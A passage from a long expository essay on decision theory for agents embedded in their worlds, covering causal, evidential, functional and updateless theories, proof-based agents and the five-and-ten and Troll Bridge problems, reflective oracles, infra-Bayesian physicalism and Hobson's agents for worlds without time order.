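Suzie doesn't know whether P is true until she chooses, whereas Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* considers agents that already know something about the results of their choices because those results caused the knowledge. Price has argued that such cases should push causal theorists towards a subjective view of causation, and Hitchcock and Stern have proposed rules that depart from CDT only when an agent has foreknowledge. Gallow, however, argues that foreknowledge creates no new problem for CDT.

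In one of his cases, Santa has left one gift for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a decorative sticker to put on either gift, and a reliable oracle announces that the gift you put it on will contain the toy. Before the announcement, all four combinations of toy and sticker placement were equally likely.

CDT first takes account of the announcement, which leaves a one-half chance that the toy is yours. It then supposes that you put the sticker on your own gift, which doesn't change what is inside. The chance stays at one half wherever the sticker goes, so CDT is indifferent. Hitchcock's rule reverses this order. It first supposes that the sticker is on your gift and then takes account of the announcement, which makes it certain that the toy is yours. If the sticker is on your sister's gift, the toy is certainly hers. The rule therefore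 recommends putting the sticker on your own gift.

Gallow sides with CDT. Suppose your sister has the sticker, she values the toy at $100, and it would cost her $90 to put the sticker on her own gift. If she paid and you could see inside the gifts, you would think she was wasting her money, whatever you saw. She controls what she can reasonably believe about the gifts but not what is in them.

This test is less persuasive in Suzie's case. An onlooker who had worked out that P was true would see that Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2. But the onlooker would also know that Suzie doesn't collect this extra $9 in any history that the laws allow.

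A second case does expose a fault in some versions of CDT. A bet on a fair coin wins $100 if it lands heads and loses $50 if it lands tails, and the oracle has announced tails. On a version that uses the coin's objective chances, the bet is worth $25 and the agent should take it. Gallow solves this by holding fixed every fact causally independent of the choice, including how the coin actually lands, so the bet is worth −$50. This works well for coins, but in Suzie's case it would require holding fixed both the distant past and the laws, which Schwarz's argument shows to be impossible.

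Gallow agrees that CDT has a different problem, which is that its advice can depend on what the agent expects to do. Suppose Death is waiting in either Aleppo or Damascus, whichever he predicted the agent would visit. If the agent is fairly sure it will go to Aleppo, CDT recommends Damascus, and vice versa. This also happens with ordinary predictions, so foreknowledge is not the cause.

### Can anything inside the world predict the choice?

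An agent that always followed CDT's advice about Death would defeat each of its own predictions. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, asks what happens when such behaviour meets a perfect predictor. Her example is a box with a red light and a green light. When someone feeds it a prediction of which light it will flash, it flashes the other one. A few lines of deterministic code could produce this behaviour. But if determinism guaranteed that something inside the world could predict everything, that predictor would have to predict the box's flash correctly even after telling the box its prediction.

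The first part of her solution is that determinism gives no such guarantee, because no list of local facts fixes the future without the further fact that nothing else exists that could interfere. In relativity, where no influence travels faster than light, some of the events that help to determine what happens here tomorrow cannot have affected anything here today.

The same is true in an unbounded Life grid. A cell at step 1,100 depends on a square of 2,201 by 2,201 cells at step 0. By step 1,000, only the inner 2,001 by 2,001 cells could have influenced that location, which leaves 840,400 cells that a predictor there cannot know about. On a finite grid this part of the argument eventually fails, because after enough steps every cell at step 0 could have influenced every location. But a predictor that is a small part of its world would still lack the memory to store the states of all those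 cells.

The second part applies even to a predictor that knows everything about the past. Its announcement helps cause what the box does, so the predictor would have to predict its own prediction before making it. Whatever it answers, the box makes that answer wrong. Ismael notes that a prediction can also make itself true. An oracle asked whether its next answer will be "yes" is right if it says yes.

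These arguments count against a perfect predictor that has to reveal its prediction to an agent that wants to defeat it. They don't rule out predictors that keep their predictions secret, as in Newcomb's problem, or that are good but imperfect. They also don't affect the bet on the past, which needs no predictor because the bookmaker can wait to see which bet Suzie takes and work out from that whether P was true.

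### Agents that act more than once

All of these agents make a single choice. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, study an agent that is part of its environment and that acts, receives a percept (its next observation) and then acts again. A hidden state s influences both the percepts and the agent's actions. In the bet on the past, the earlier slice would correspond to s. But their model requires every action to have nonzero probability under every hidden state, so only Ahmed's chancy version fits it exactly.

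Let h be the record of actions and percepts so far, a the next action, e the percept that follows it and u(e) the utility of that percept. Every version calculates the value of an action in the same way, working back from the last step of the agent's life:

V(h, a) = Σ P(e | …) × (u(e) + V(h, a, e))

Here V(h, a, e) is the value of carrying on with the policy after e. The versions differ in what replaces the dots, and so in what the agent believes about the hidden state:

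| Version | Probability of the next percept | Belief about the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | P(e given h, a) | P(s given h, a) |
| Policy-evidential | P(e given h, a and the policy's later actions) | P(s given h, a and the policy's later actions) |
| Causal | P(e given h, do(a)) | P(s given h) |

EDT has two versions because an agent can treat either its next action or its whole future policy as evidence. CDT could also be written with an intervention on the whole policy, but Everitt and colleagues prove that this makes no difference. An intervention cuts the arrow from the hidden state to the action, so a future action set by intervention is not evidence about that state. It can affect only the percepts that come after it, so intervening on future actions as well doesn't change the probability of the next percept.

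Their main example involves a parasite that makes people want to pet kittens. Half of all agents have it, and being ill lowers their utility by 10. A doctor can remove it, but treatment lowers utility by 4. Among agents who skip the doctor, healthy ones always meet a kitten and infected ones meet one 20 per cent of the time. Petting the kitten adds 1 to utility, and infected agents do it 80 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for healthy agents. Agents following either version of evidential decision theory don't pet the kitten, because petting it would be evidence that they are infected.

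An action-evidential agent that skips the doctor has a 40 per cent chance of seeing no kitten, which would mean it is ill. If it does meet a kitten and doesn't pet it, the chance that it is ill is 1 in 21. Skipping the doctor is therefore worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21), or about −4.3, so the agent pays the doctor. A policy-evidential agent counts its future refusal to pet the kitten as evidence from the start. This lowers the probability of seeing no kitten to 10/31 and makes skipping the doctor worth about −3.5, so the agent skips the doctor.

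This result depends on the model requiring a second yes-or-no action even when there is no kitten, with a 50 per cent chance of each answer. Conditioning on that meaningless answer halves the weight of the histories without a kitten, all of which involve the parasite. Without this requirement, the policy of not petting any kitten that appears would be consistent with the behaviour of 84 per cent of infected agents and 80 per cent of healthy ones, since most infected agents never meet a kitten. Skipping the doctor would then be worth about −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent would go to the doctor too.

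The difference is clearer in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing and the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. The policy of looking and then taking only the opaque box, whatever it contains, has an action-evidential value of $500,000, because looking is not evidence about the contents. Its policy-evidential value is $990,000, because the later choice of one box already counts as evidence that the box is full. An agent using either value would not look, since it can foresee that it would take both boxes after seeing the contents.

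All three formulas use a time order, because each adds up utilities step by step and a policy chooses each action in response to earlier percepts. The action-evidential formula also depends on which action comes next, since it ignores the evidence from later ones. The policy-evidential formula includes that evidence, and Everitt and colleagues call its conditional probability "atemporal". Both evidential formulas need only the joint probabilities of actions and percepts, not causal arrows.

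The causal formula also needs the causal arrows, which in this model all run from earlier to later. It depends, too, on which uncertainties the modeller puts into the hidden state and which the modeller treats as chance. Treating them all as chance leaves the probabilities of actions and percepts unchanged, but causal and action-evidential agents then always agree. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for dividing the two. They also acknowledge that none of these agents fully models itself as part of its environment. If an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of its own program, the copy defects exactly when the agent does, but their causal graphs leave out this logical link.

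## Can an agent choose by treating its decision as a mathematical fact?

Two pocket calculators give the same answer to 7 × 8 because both carry out the same calculation, even though neither affects the other. An agent and an exact copy of it are linked in the same way. In timeless decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote up in 2010, an agent treats its choice as the answer to such a calculation. It considers what would follow if its algorithm gave a certain output everywhere it runs.

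Updateless decision theory (Wei Dai, 2009) and functional decision theory (Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, 2017) both combine this idea with the view that the agent should choose a whole policy without first updating on what it has observed.

### Two copies in one grid

Suppose a Life grid contains two copies of the same deciding pattern, far apart, and their surroundings match for 1,000 cells in every direction. Influence travels at most one cell per step, so the two patterns go through exactly the same states for 1,000 steps. Within that time each makes a particular cell live to cooperate or dead to defect. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use these payoffs for the agent:

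| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the copy cooperates, CDT values cooperating at 2p and defecting at 2p + 1, so it recommends defecting. But this calculation gives weight to histories in which the copies choose differently, and no such history follows from this starting slice.

If we hold the laws fixed, as Dorr does, a different choice would require a different starting slice. That slice might differ near only one copy or near both, so fixing the laws doesn't determine whether the other copy's choice would change too. Timeless decision theory instead supposes that the algorithm itself gave a different output, so both cells change together. Cooperating is then worth 2 and defecting is worth 1.

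Cooperating can still be better when the opponent is an imperfect copy of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent that matches the agent's choice 80 per cent of the time. The expected payoff is then 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for cooperating and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 for defecting. With these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever the opponent matches more than 75 per cent of the time.

EDT also recommends cooperating with a copy, but the two approaches recommend different actions in a case of blackmail. An agent thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether the scandal has happened and can predict the agent perfectly. The researcher sends a message asking for $100 million if and only if either there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The message explains all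 this.

An agent that follows EDT pays when it receives the message, because refusing would be evidence of the scandal. Agents that pay lose $100 million in 99.6 per cent of cases and $150 million in the rest, an average of $100.2 million. Agents that refuse lose $0.6 million on average. The scandal does not depend on the agent's algorithm, so supposing a different output changes who gets the message but not how often scandals happen.

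A causal decision theorist might hope to get the benefits of the algorithmic view by rewriting its own program. Soares and Fallenstein show that CDT recommends a rewrite that makes the agent cooperate only if the agent has not yet been copied, because the copy will then inherit the change. Once the copy exists, changing one program no longer causes a change in the other. The rewritten agent would therefore cooperate in problems that began after the rewrite and defect in older ones. In a world without a causal direction, nothing would determine which problems were older.

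### Choosing by proof

The algorithmic view needs a way to work out what follows from an output. In proof-based updateless decision theory, "follows" means "follows by logic". The agent has a description of its world as a program E(), which computes the outcome, and a description of its own algorithm A(), which computes its policy. A program can contain a description of itself by a standard technique. The procedure uses Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers:

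1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst, and list the available policies.
2. Take the best outcome. For each policy in turn, check whether the axioms prove "if A() gives this policy, then E() gives this outcome".
3. Adopt the first policy that has such a proof.
4. If no policy has one, go on to the next outcome.

In the grid with two copies, E() runs the Life rule from the starting slice and returns the first copy's payoff. The agent first looks for a proof that one of its policies gives a payoff of 3. It finds none, because no history gives the two copies different choices. It then looks for a proof of a payoff of 2. It can prove from the axioms that if A() gives "cooperate", both copies cooperate and the payoff is 2, so it cooperates.

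This agent doesn't need to be told where it is in the grid, because any proof must already trace how the output of A() affects the payoff. The statements it proves also don't refer to time. Such an agent would win Suzie's bet on the past, because taking Bet 2 logically implies P.

### The five-and-ten problem

Logical implication can also mislead an agent badly, as a problem in Demski and Garrabrant's survey of embedded agency illustrates. An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and its utility U() is the amount it takes. It looks for a proof of what each choice would bring and takes the note with the higher proven value. Suppose the first sentence it checks is this one, called S:

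"If A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0."

The agent can find a proof of the second half, even though it looks absurd. The argument depends on Löb's theorem, which states that if the axioms prove "if S is provable, then S is true", they also prove S.

1. Suppose S is provable.
2. The agent finds the proof and takes $5, since 5 is more than 0.
3. The first half of S is then true.
4. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the agent did not take $10.
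5. If S is provable, therefore, it is true, and the axioms can prove this.
6. By Löb's theorem, S is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes $5.

Every step is valid and S is true, but S is true only because the agent acted on it. The result depends on the order of the search. If the agent had first checked the sentence in which taking the $10 yields $10, it would have found an easy proof and taken the $10.

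Soares and Fallenstein's procedure avoids the trap by first trying to prove that an action leads to the best outcome. Suppose it starts with "if A() = 5 then U() = 10". Taking $5 always brings $5, so the statement could be provable only if the axioms proved that the agent does not take $5. But the agent would take $5 once it proved the statement, and the axioms would have proved something false. If the axioms are sound, the statement therefore has no proof. The agent then proves "if A() = 10 then U() = 10" and takes $10.

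This repair requires the agent to know whether a proof exists at all. No computer can always determine that, so no pattern in Life could run the procedure. The repair also works only when a policy guarantees an outcome, so it doesn't suit worlds involving chance.

This protection does not apply when the procedure judges other programs. Suppose a program always outputs "Low", and the outcomes of "High", "Medium" and "Low" would be 3, 2 and 1. We can prove from the axioms that the program never outputs "Medium", so we can also prove that if it did, the outcome would be 3. The procedure may therefore return "Medium" as the program's best policy.

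Another repair, called playing chicken, makes the agent immediately take any option it proves it will not take. If the axioms are consistent, this rule never applies, but it prevents proofs about what the agent will not do. Its drawback appears in a problem called Troll Bridge. Staying put is worth 0. Crossing the bridge is worth 10 if the axioms are consistent, but −10 if they are inconsistent, because a troll then blows up the bridge.

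Suppose the agent can prove that crossing is worth −10. It would then cross only if it had also proved a contradiction, or had proved that it would not cross and so triggered the chicken rule. Either would mean the axioms were inconsistent, so crossing really would be worth −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing is worth −10, so it does not cross even though the bridge is safe.

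One can also give every option a small probability, so that supposing the agent takes it creates no contradiction. But the agent then learns what happens when it takes an option by accident. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that would take the best action only if cosmic rays had damaged it. Given that it takes this action, the agent expects to be damaged and would pay a large sum to be reset, so the action looks bad because of the damage that would have led to it.

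### Where direction returns

Although the proofs don't mention time, they can still depend on which end of a history the agent starts from. Suppose the two copies live in a reversible automaton, and E() reads the agent's payoff from a description of the last slice. Suppose also that the agent considers only proofs too short to compute the world's history back through the agent's own deliberation.

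If the last slice records a payoff of 2, the agent can prove E() = 2 without considering its choice. It can then prove both "if I cooperate, the payoff is 2" and "if I defect, the payoff is 2", so it takes whichever policy is first on its list. The only consistent last slice is therefore one that records mutual cooperation if cooperating is listed first, or mutual defection if defecting is. The agent's choice depends on the arbitrary order of its list, whereas proofs from the first slice led it to cooperate.

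In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Vladimir Slepnev, a person and a proof-based agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The agent can simulate the person completely. The person knows this and writes 9, and the agent predicts this and writes 1. The person in effect has a first-mover advantage, whichever of them writes first, because the agent's choice depends on the person's and not the reverse.

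Functional decision theory represents such dependences in a graph like a causal graph, with an arrow from a computation to each fact that depends on it. But a world made of cells has no given list of computations. In the discussion around *Decisions with Non-Logical Counterfactuals*, a critic asked what counts as a "subprogram" in a Game of Life grid, and whether the definition would also include programs running on computers built inside the grid. The defender agreed that the problem was deep and unsolved, but denied having introduced it, since any agent that uses functional decision theory must recognise its own algorithm wherever it runs.

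What a blinker computes depends on the definition of computation. If horizontal stands for 0 and vertical for 1, the blinker computes whether the number of steps so far is odd or even. If the code can change from step to step, the same blinker can be said to compute any sequence of bits, including an agent's decisions. A usable definition would have to exclude codes that supply the whole result themselves. It would also have to recognise the same algorithm in an unfamiliar encoding and, as Soares and Fallenstein note, specify how to treat programs that model the agent only imperfectly.

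Time-symmetric automata add another difficulty. The reversed history of a pattern that makes a decision also obeys the rule, so part of the grid could contain the agent's whole deliberation in reverse, with its output at the earlier end. Functional decision theory seems to have to count this as a copy of the agent, because it contains the same calculation. The algorithm's physical effects would then spread towards later steps from one copy and towards earlier steps from the other. If the two sets of effects met, the graph might contain a loop.

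### Choosing the decision rule

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) formalises the graph. Each ordinary variable gets a second variable for its mechanism, which sets the ordinary variable's probabilities given its causes. The mechanism for the agent's decision is the agent's decision rule. EDT conditions on the decision, CDT intervenes on the decision, and functional decision theory (FDT) intervenes on the decision rule.

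"Updateless" theories evaluate decision rules without conditioning on what the agent currently sees, and "updateful" ones condition on it. The table lists what each theory recommends in Newcomb's problem, in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, and in the prisoner's dilemma against a twin.

| | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
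| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

When both boxes are transparent, the predictor puts in the million if it expects the agent to take one box on seeing it. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, an agent that always takes both boxes wins $11,000 on average. An agent that takes one box when the million is there, and both when it is not, wins $990,010 on average. An agent gets the larger amount by choosing its rule without updating on what it sees. Updateless CDT still defects against the twin, so the choice there depends on how the graph connects the two copies.

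On the ordinary physical reading, the shared source code causes both agents' policies. Intervening on one policy leaves the other unchanged, so defecting is better. On the logical reading, an arrow runs from the agent's policy to its twin's, though the twin would draw it in the opposite direction. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the two policies might be said to cause each other, but they avoid this cycle by modelling the world from one agent's viewpoint. The arrow's direction therefore depends on the chosen viewpoint, as causal direction does in Price's account.

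Suppose a predictor fills the second transparent box if and only if it predicts that the agent will actually take one box. An agent that takes one box only when that box is empty makes every prediction false, like the reversing loop in Life. MacDermott and colleagues also use the decision rule to remove this loop, by letting the prediction depend on the rule, for example on what the agent would do if the box were full. The rule can then come before the prediction, and the decision after it.

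Nobody knows how an agent could discover a logical graph. One can in principle learn what CDT needs by assigning acts at random to similar agents and recording the results, but MacDermott and colleagues point out that no comparable experiment makes an algorithm give a different output everywhere. They suggest that updateless EDT could probably replace FDT, because it needs only ordinary probabilities and the two seem to disagree only in problems that may not be well defined.

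Schwarz similarly objects that Yudkowsky and Soares ask what would happen if a mathematical function gave a different output, but don't explain how to calculate the probabilities. In a fixed Life history, a different output is as impossible as 7 × 8 = 57. *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* suggests that such suppositions are more about the agent's knowledge than about the physical world. In its example, two players get 10 each if both choose A and nothing otherwise. A player can conclude that A is best if told either that both will choose alike or that the other will choose A.

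This is a reasonable account of how an agent can consider options it will not take, but it doesn't specify which beliefs the agent should keep while doing so. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* describes the problem as "mostly settled" but acknowledges that a detailed theory still has to be worked out.

### Replacing the output signal

An agent can avoid supposing logical impossibilities if its world model takes its action as an input. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) starts from such a model and examines how it could contain other agents of the same kind. Suppose two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If both were deterministic programs that could predict each other, whichever was going to lose could always switch, so no pair of choices would be consistent. If each tried to predict by simulating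 the other, both simulations would run forever.

A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions of the form "does program M return 1 with probability greater than p?", where M may consult the same oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. Consider a program that asks whether it will return 1 with probability greater than one half, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle can avoid a contradiction by answering yes half the time, so that the program returns 1 with probability exactly one half. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that there is an oracle that can answer all such questions at once.

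They imagine an agent inside a probabilistic cellular automaton that is able to run any program and whose laws include the oracle. The agent has two possible actions, 0 and 1, and chooses as follows:

1. It considers a simulation of the world with its output signal replaced by 0, and another with the signal replaced by 1.
2. It takes the utilities of the results, u₀ and u₁, on a scale from 0 to 1.
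3. It describes a program that returns 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1) / 2, averaged over whatever chance there is in the two simulations.
4. It asks the oracle whether this program returns 1 with probability greater than one half, and does action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no.

For example, if action 0 brings $20 and action 1 brings $15, their utilities might be 1 and 0.75. The program then returns 1 with probability 0.375, so the agent takes action 0. The five-and-ten trap can't arise here because the agent gets the value of each action from its own simulation and never has to prove anything about what it will do.

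But replacing the signal brings back causal decision theory. Someone has to identify the cells that carry the output, and the simulation then runs forwards from them. Suppose two of these agents play the twin prisoner's dilemma, where action 1 is defecting and each agent's utility is its payoff divided by 3. Defecting adds one third to an agent's utility whatever the other agent does, so the program returns 1 with probability two thirds and both agents defect. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing its strategy alone.

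### Universal agents that predict themselves

Reflective oracles also solve one problem with AIXI, which is that its hypotheses do not include worlds that contain other AIXI agents. Wyeth and Hutter think a version with such an oracle, called reflective AIXI, deserves more attention. An ordinary program can approach at least one reflective oracle through successive guesses, so reflective AIXI is easier to approximate than the original. But it still assumes unlimited computing power, so it is a poor guide to agents that are small parts of their worlds.

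*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops a version in which the agent also predicts its own actions. Its hypotheses are "universes", each giving probabilities for every sequence of the agent's actions and percepts. The agent chooses using action-evidential decision theory. The paper sets aside functional and policy-evidential decision theory as hard to formalise in this setting. An agent that gives enough weight to universes in which its opponent runs the same policy will cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma.

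It has a reason to take such universes seriously, because shared programs make shorter descriptions. In the paper's informal approximation, the similarity between an agent's policy and its environment is

K(policy) + K(environment) − K(both together)

up to a constant, where K is the length in bits of the shortest description. Suppose the policy takes 1,000 bits and an environment that contains a copy takes 1,300, but the two together take only 1,350. The similarity is then 950 bits, so the combination gets roughly 2^950 times the weight it would have if the two parts were unrelated. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that a simplicity-based prior of this kind always connects policies and environments to some extent. An agent can therefore treat its choice as evidence about a copy without first deciding exactly what counts as a subprogram.

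An agent can condition on an action only if it gives that action nonzero probability. It can ensure this for every action by giving some probability to a universe in which everything happens at random. But if its other hypotheses rule an action out, conditioning on that action will make it believe it lives in the random universe, which is the cosmic-ray problem again.

Both of these 2025 papers assume a time order, but only for the agent's own record. Actions and percepts alternate in this record, and each prediction uses only the earlier entries. When the environment is separate from the agent, Wyeth and Hutter's "chronological" condition means that the probability of a percept cannot depend on later actions. A computable hypothesis could still search every history of the looped Life grid, pick a consistent one, and then list what the agent does and sees in it. So these agents could in principle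 learn about a world with time loops, but only if their own experience came in a single sequence.

They also keep part of AIXI's separation from its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* leaves out the possibility that an agent, or something else in its world, could change the agent's policy. An earlier proposal by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring goes much further, treating the agent as only a collection of bits in the world's computation. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this proposal is useful as a theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

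### Which computations does the universe run?

Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism, proposed in 2021, gives up labelled actions and percepts but keeps enough structure to define a choice. The agent has joint beliefs about the physical state of the world and the output of every program. "Infra-Bayesian" means that the agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and judges each policy by the worst distribution in the set. Because the agent's beliefs cover its own program, it can evaluate a policy by supposing that this program gives the outputs the policy requires.

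The theory uses an operation called the bridge transform to turn these beliefs into beliefs about which programs the universe runs. Roughly, the transform holds the physical state fixed and checks whether a program's output could have been different. If the hypothesis rules out every other output, the universe must be running the program.

Suppose a program P returns 0 or 1. Under one hypothesis, a cell in the grid is live if and only if P returns 1. A live cell is then inconsistent with P returning 0, so the universe runs P. Under another hypothesis, the cell is live whatever P returns, so the physical state fits either output and the transform gives no reason to think that P is running. Both hypotheses fit the same history, so what the universe runs depends on a hypothesis about how its states vary with mathematical facts, as well as on the states.

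This test does not require a time order. The physical state can be a whole world history, and the cell that depends on P can be in the first slice or the last. The test is asymmetric in another way, because it varies program outputs while keeping the physical state fixed and never does the reverse.

The bridge transform can show that a program is running but not that it isn't. When the physical state fits several of the program's outputs, the agent's set of beliefs includes both the possibility that the program is running and the possibility that it isn't. This restricts what an agent can want if it judges policies by the worst case. If it wants a program to run, the worst case is that the program isn't running, and the agent can improve on this by making some part of the world depend on the program's output. But if it wants a program not to run, nothing it does can change the worst case,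 which is that the program is running.

Kosoy therefore requires the agent's preferences to be monotonic, meaning that running more computations can never make the world worse. Such an agent can value a happy mind more than a suffering one, but it can never prefer that the suffering mind not exist. Most people would reject that view, so the theory in this form does not describe an agent that shares their values.

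## What would a decision rule with no inputs, outputs or time order look like?

In the looped Life grid, a computer finds the world's history by generating every candidate and discarding those that break a rule. Donald Hobson's *Intelligence without causality* (2020) describes an agent for such worlds. It has no inputs or outputs, only n links that Hobson calls "aputs", each of which is 0 or 1. An aput is a correlation that the laws of physics enforce between the agent's algorithm and some part of the outside world.

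The agent chooses a set S of permitted combinations of link values. The computer discards any candidate history whose links take a combination outside S, just as it discards one that breaks the Life rule. For example, a thermostat with one link to the temperature and one to the heater might permit only "cold, heater on" and "warm, heater off". The set is the same whether the thermostat reacts to the temperature or causes it.

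### From sixteen agents to two

Two links have four possible combinations of values: 00, 01, 10 and 11. S can be any collection of these, so there are 16 possible agents. Physics may not allow them all, so Hobson requires the agent to choose S from a family C of allowed sets. Each kind of physics gives a different family. The table counts the sets for two links and for four links (two inputs and two outputs).

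| What physics requires | Two links | Four links |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 65,536 |
| At most one output for each input | 9 | 625 |
| Exactly one output for each input | 4 | 256 |
| The same, and the first output cannot depend on the second input | 4 | 64 |
| A reversible agent | 2 | 24 |

There are four possible agents with two links and exactly one output for each input. One always outputs 0, one always outputs 1, one copies its input and one flips it. A reversible agent can only copy or flip its input, because always giving the same output would erase the input. Hobson suggests that this limit would apply to an agent built from reversible parts with nowhere to dump unwanted information.

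The second row describes a stranger power, the ability to prevent an input. If an agent permits no output for some input, no history with that input survives, so the agent never receives it. Hobson compares this to an "outcome pump", a device that prevents unwanted events by making them contradictory.

Time order appears only in the fourth row, as one more restriction on S. An agent with two rounds of input and output must choose its first output before the second input arrives, which excludes three-quarters of the sets in the row above.

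### The rule

A world model h is the set of link values that the rest of the world permits. The combinations that survive are those that both the world and the agent permit, written h ∩ S. Hobson's rule is to choose the S in C that maximises

Σ w(h) × U(h ∩ S)

where the sum runs over all world models, w(h) is the weight of a model and U is the utility of a set of surviving combinations. The weight is 2^(−k), where k is the number of states in the smallest Turing machine that can check whether a combination belongs to h. This is close to AIXI's weighting.

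Unlike AIXI's calculation, Hobson's formula contains no record of past observations. The agent chooses all of S at once, including its response to every input it might receive. It can still learn in effect, because its best response to an input depends only on the world models where that input occurs. In the other models, its response to that input makes no difference to its utility.

In the bet on the past, suppose this agent's links carry the bet it takes and the payoff it gets. If the agent is certain of determinism, its world model permits only "Bet 1, lose $1" and "Bet 2, win $1". It therefore takes Bet 2, without having to decide whether to hold the past or the laws fixed.

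### Transparent Newcomb without time

Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes is a better test, because the agent sees the prediction before it acts. One link represents whether the second box is full or empty, and the other represents whether the agent takes one box or two. Suppose the predictor fills the second box if and only if the agent actually goes on to take only that box. The world model then permits two combinations, "full, one box" and "empty, two boxes".

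If the first link is an input and the second an output, the agent has four policies, as *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* also notes.

| Policy | Surviving histories | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | full, one box | $1,000,000 |
| Always take both | empty, two boxes | $1,000 |
| One if full, both if empty | full, one box; empty, two boxes | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Both if full, one if empty | none | none |

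Hobson's rule prefers the first policy to the second. No history in the world model contains both a full box and an agent who takes the extra $1,000, even though an agent looking at a full box might want to take it.

The last policy makes every prediction false. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* avoids this by using the usual version, in which the prediction depends only on what the agent would do if it saw a full box, so every policy has exactly one history.

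Hobson's two links cannot represent the usual version, because the usual predictor responds to what would happen and a world model restricts what does happen. Agents that always take one box end up with "full, one box", and agents that always take both end up with "empty, two boxes", so the world model would have to permit both combinations. The third policy would then leave two histories again, although in the usual version it leaves only the one with the full box.

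Adding links solves this. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent in front of a full box, and the simulation's two links count as the agent's own. The world model now requires the simulated box to be full, and the real box to be full exactly when the simulated agent takes one box. If physics also makes the agent respond the same way in the simulation and in reality, only four of the 65,536 possible sets remain. Each leaves exactly one history, and the agent does best with either of the two policies that take one box when the box is full.

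But the modeller has to decide whether the simulation is part of the agent. If it is part of the surroundings, the prediction is already fixed in each world model. Taking both boxes then brings an extra $1,000 in every model, so Hobson's rule recommends it, as CDT does. The formula keeps each h the same while S varies, so the agent cannot influence anything the modeller puts into h. The rule needs no time order, but it still depends heavily on where the modeller draws the boundary between agent and world.

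Arbital describes a way to make money from the usual version. The agent takes one box if and only if the stock market rises that day, and waits until the market closes before choosing. If the box is full that morning, the agent knows the market will rise and can buy options. If the market is equally likely to rise or fall, this costs the agent $499,500 on average compared with always taking one box, but the trading profits could be much larger. In Hobson's terms, the market is a third link. A world model in which the market rises allows only the history with the full box, and one in which it falls allows only the history with the empty box. This also works with the predictor in the table, because the market determines which history occurs.

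### What are several histories worth, or none?

To compare all four policies in the table, the agent also needs utilities for the last two. Hobson's formula accepts any values for them. Suppose the agent values a single history at the number of dollars it brings. There are several natural ways to value the pair of histories that the third policy leaves:

- Adding them gives $1,001,000, so the agent adopts the third policy.
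- Averaging them gives $500,500, so it always takes one box.
- Counting only the worse one gives $1,000, and again it always takes one box.

Adding makes sense if both histories are equally real, and averaging if one of them occurs at random. The laws of the world do not specify which is the case, so the agent's choice depends on whether people in the marked histories really exist, a question Yudkowsky left open.

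The utility of having no history matters just as much. If every surviving history would be worse than nothing, an agent that can produce a contradiction will do so. The value of an outcome pump also depends on how chance is modeled. Suppose a lottery ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and the agent can refuse to permit a loss. If a single world model permits both results, only the winning history survives and the agent is certain to win. If winning and losing are separate world models, refusing to lose leaves the losing model with no history, and the winning model's weight is still one in a million. If having no history is worth the same as losing, the refusal gains nothing.

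Separate models seem right for an ordinary lottery, where physics has already determined the result or its probability, while a single model seems right where the laws leave both results open, as with the copying loop in Life. But an agent inside the world might find it very hard to tell which case it is in, because in both it knows only that two results are possible.

Hobson notes that if a history in which nobody switches the agent on is consistent, the agent can do nothing about it. A contradictory policy then leaves a world without the agent. The utility of the empty set should be the value of that world, which will usually differ between world models, but the formula gives the empty set the same utility in all of them. One repair would be to let U depend on h as well as on the surviving link values. An agent that cared about anything beyond its links would need this change anyway.

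Hobson also mentions that the agent may not be a black box to the physics around it. Its internal variables might have their own consistency checks, linked to the surroundings in several places. An agent that runs Hobson's rule is itself a computation, and in a looped world that computation could have several consistent results or none.

The search is also enormous. With n links there are 2^(2^n) sets, so ten links give about 1.8 × 10^308. Making five of them inputs and five outputs reduces the number to about 1.5 × 10^48. Hobson acknowledges that the search space is exponentially larger than AIXI's. This is a smaller problem than the missing utilities, because AIXI can't be run either.

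### Cartesian frames

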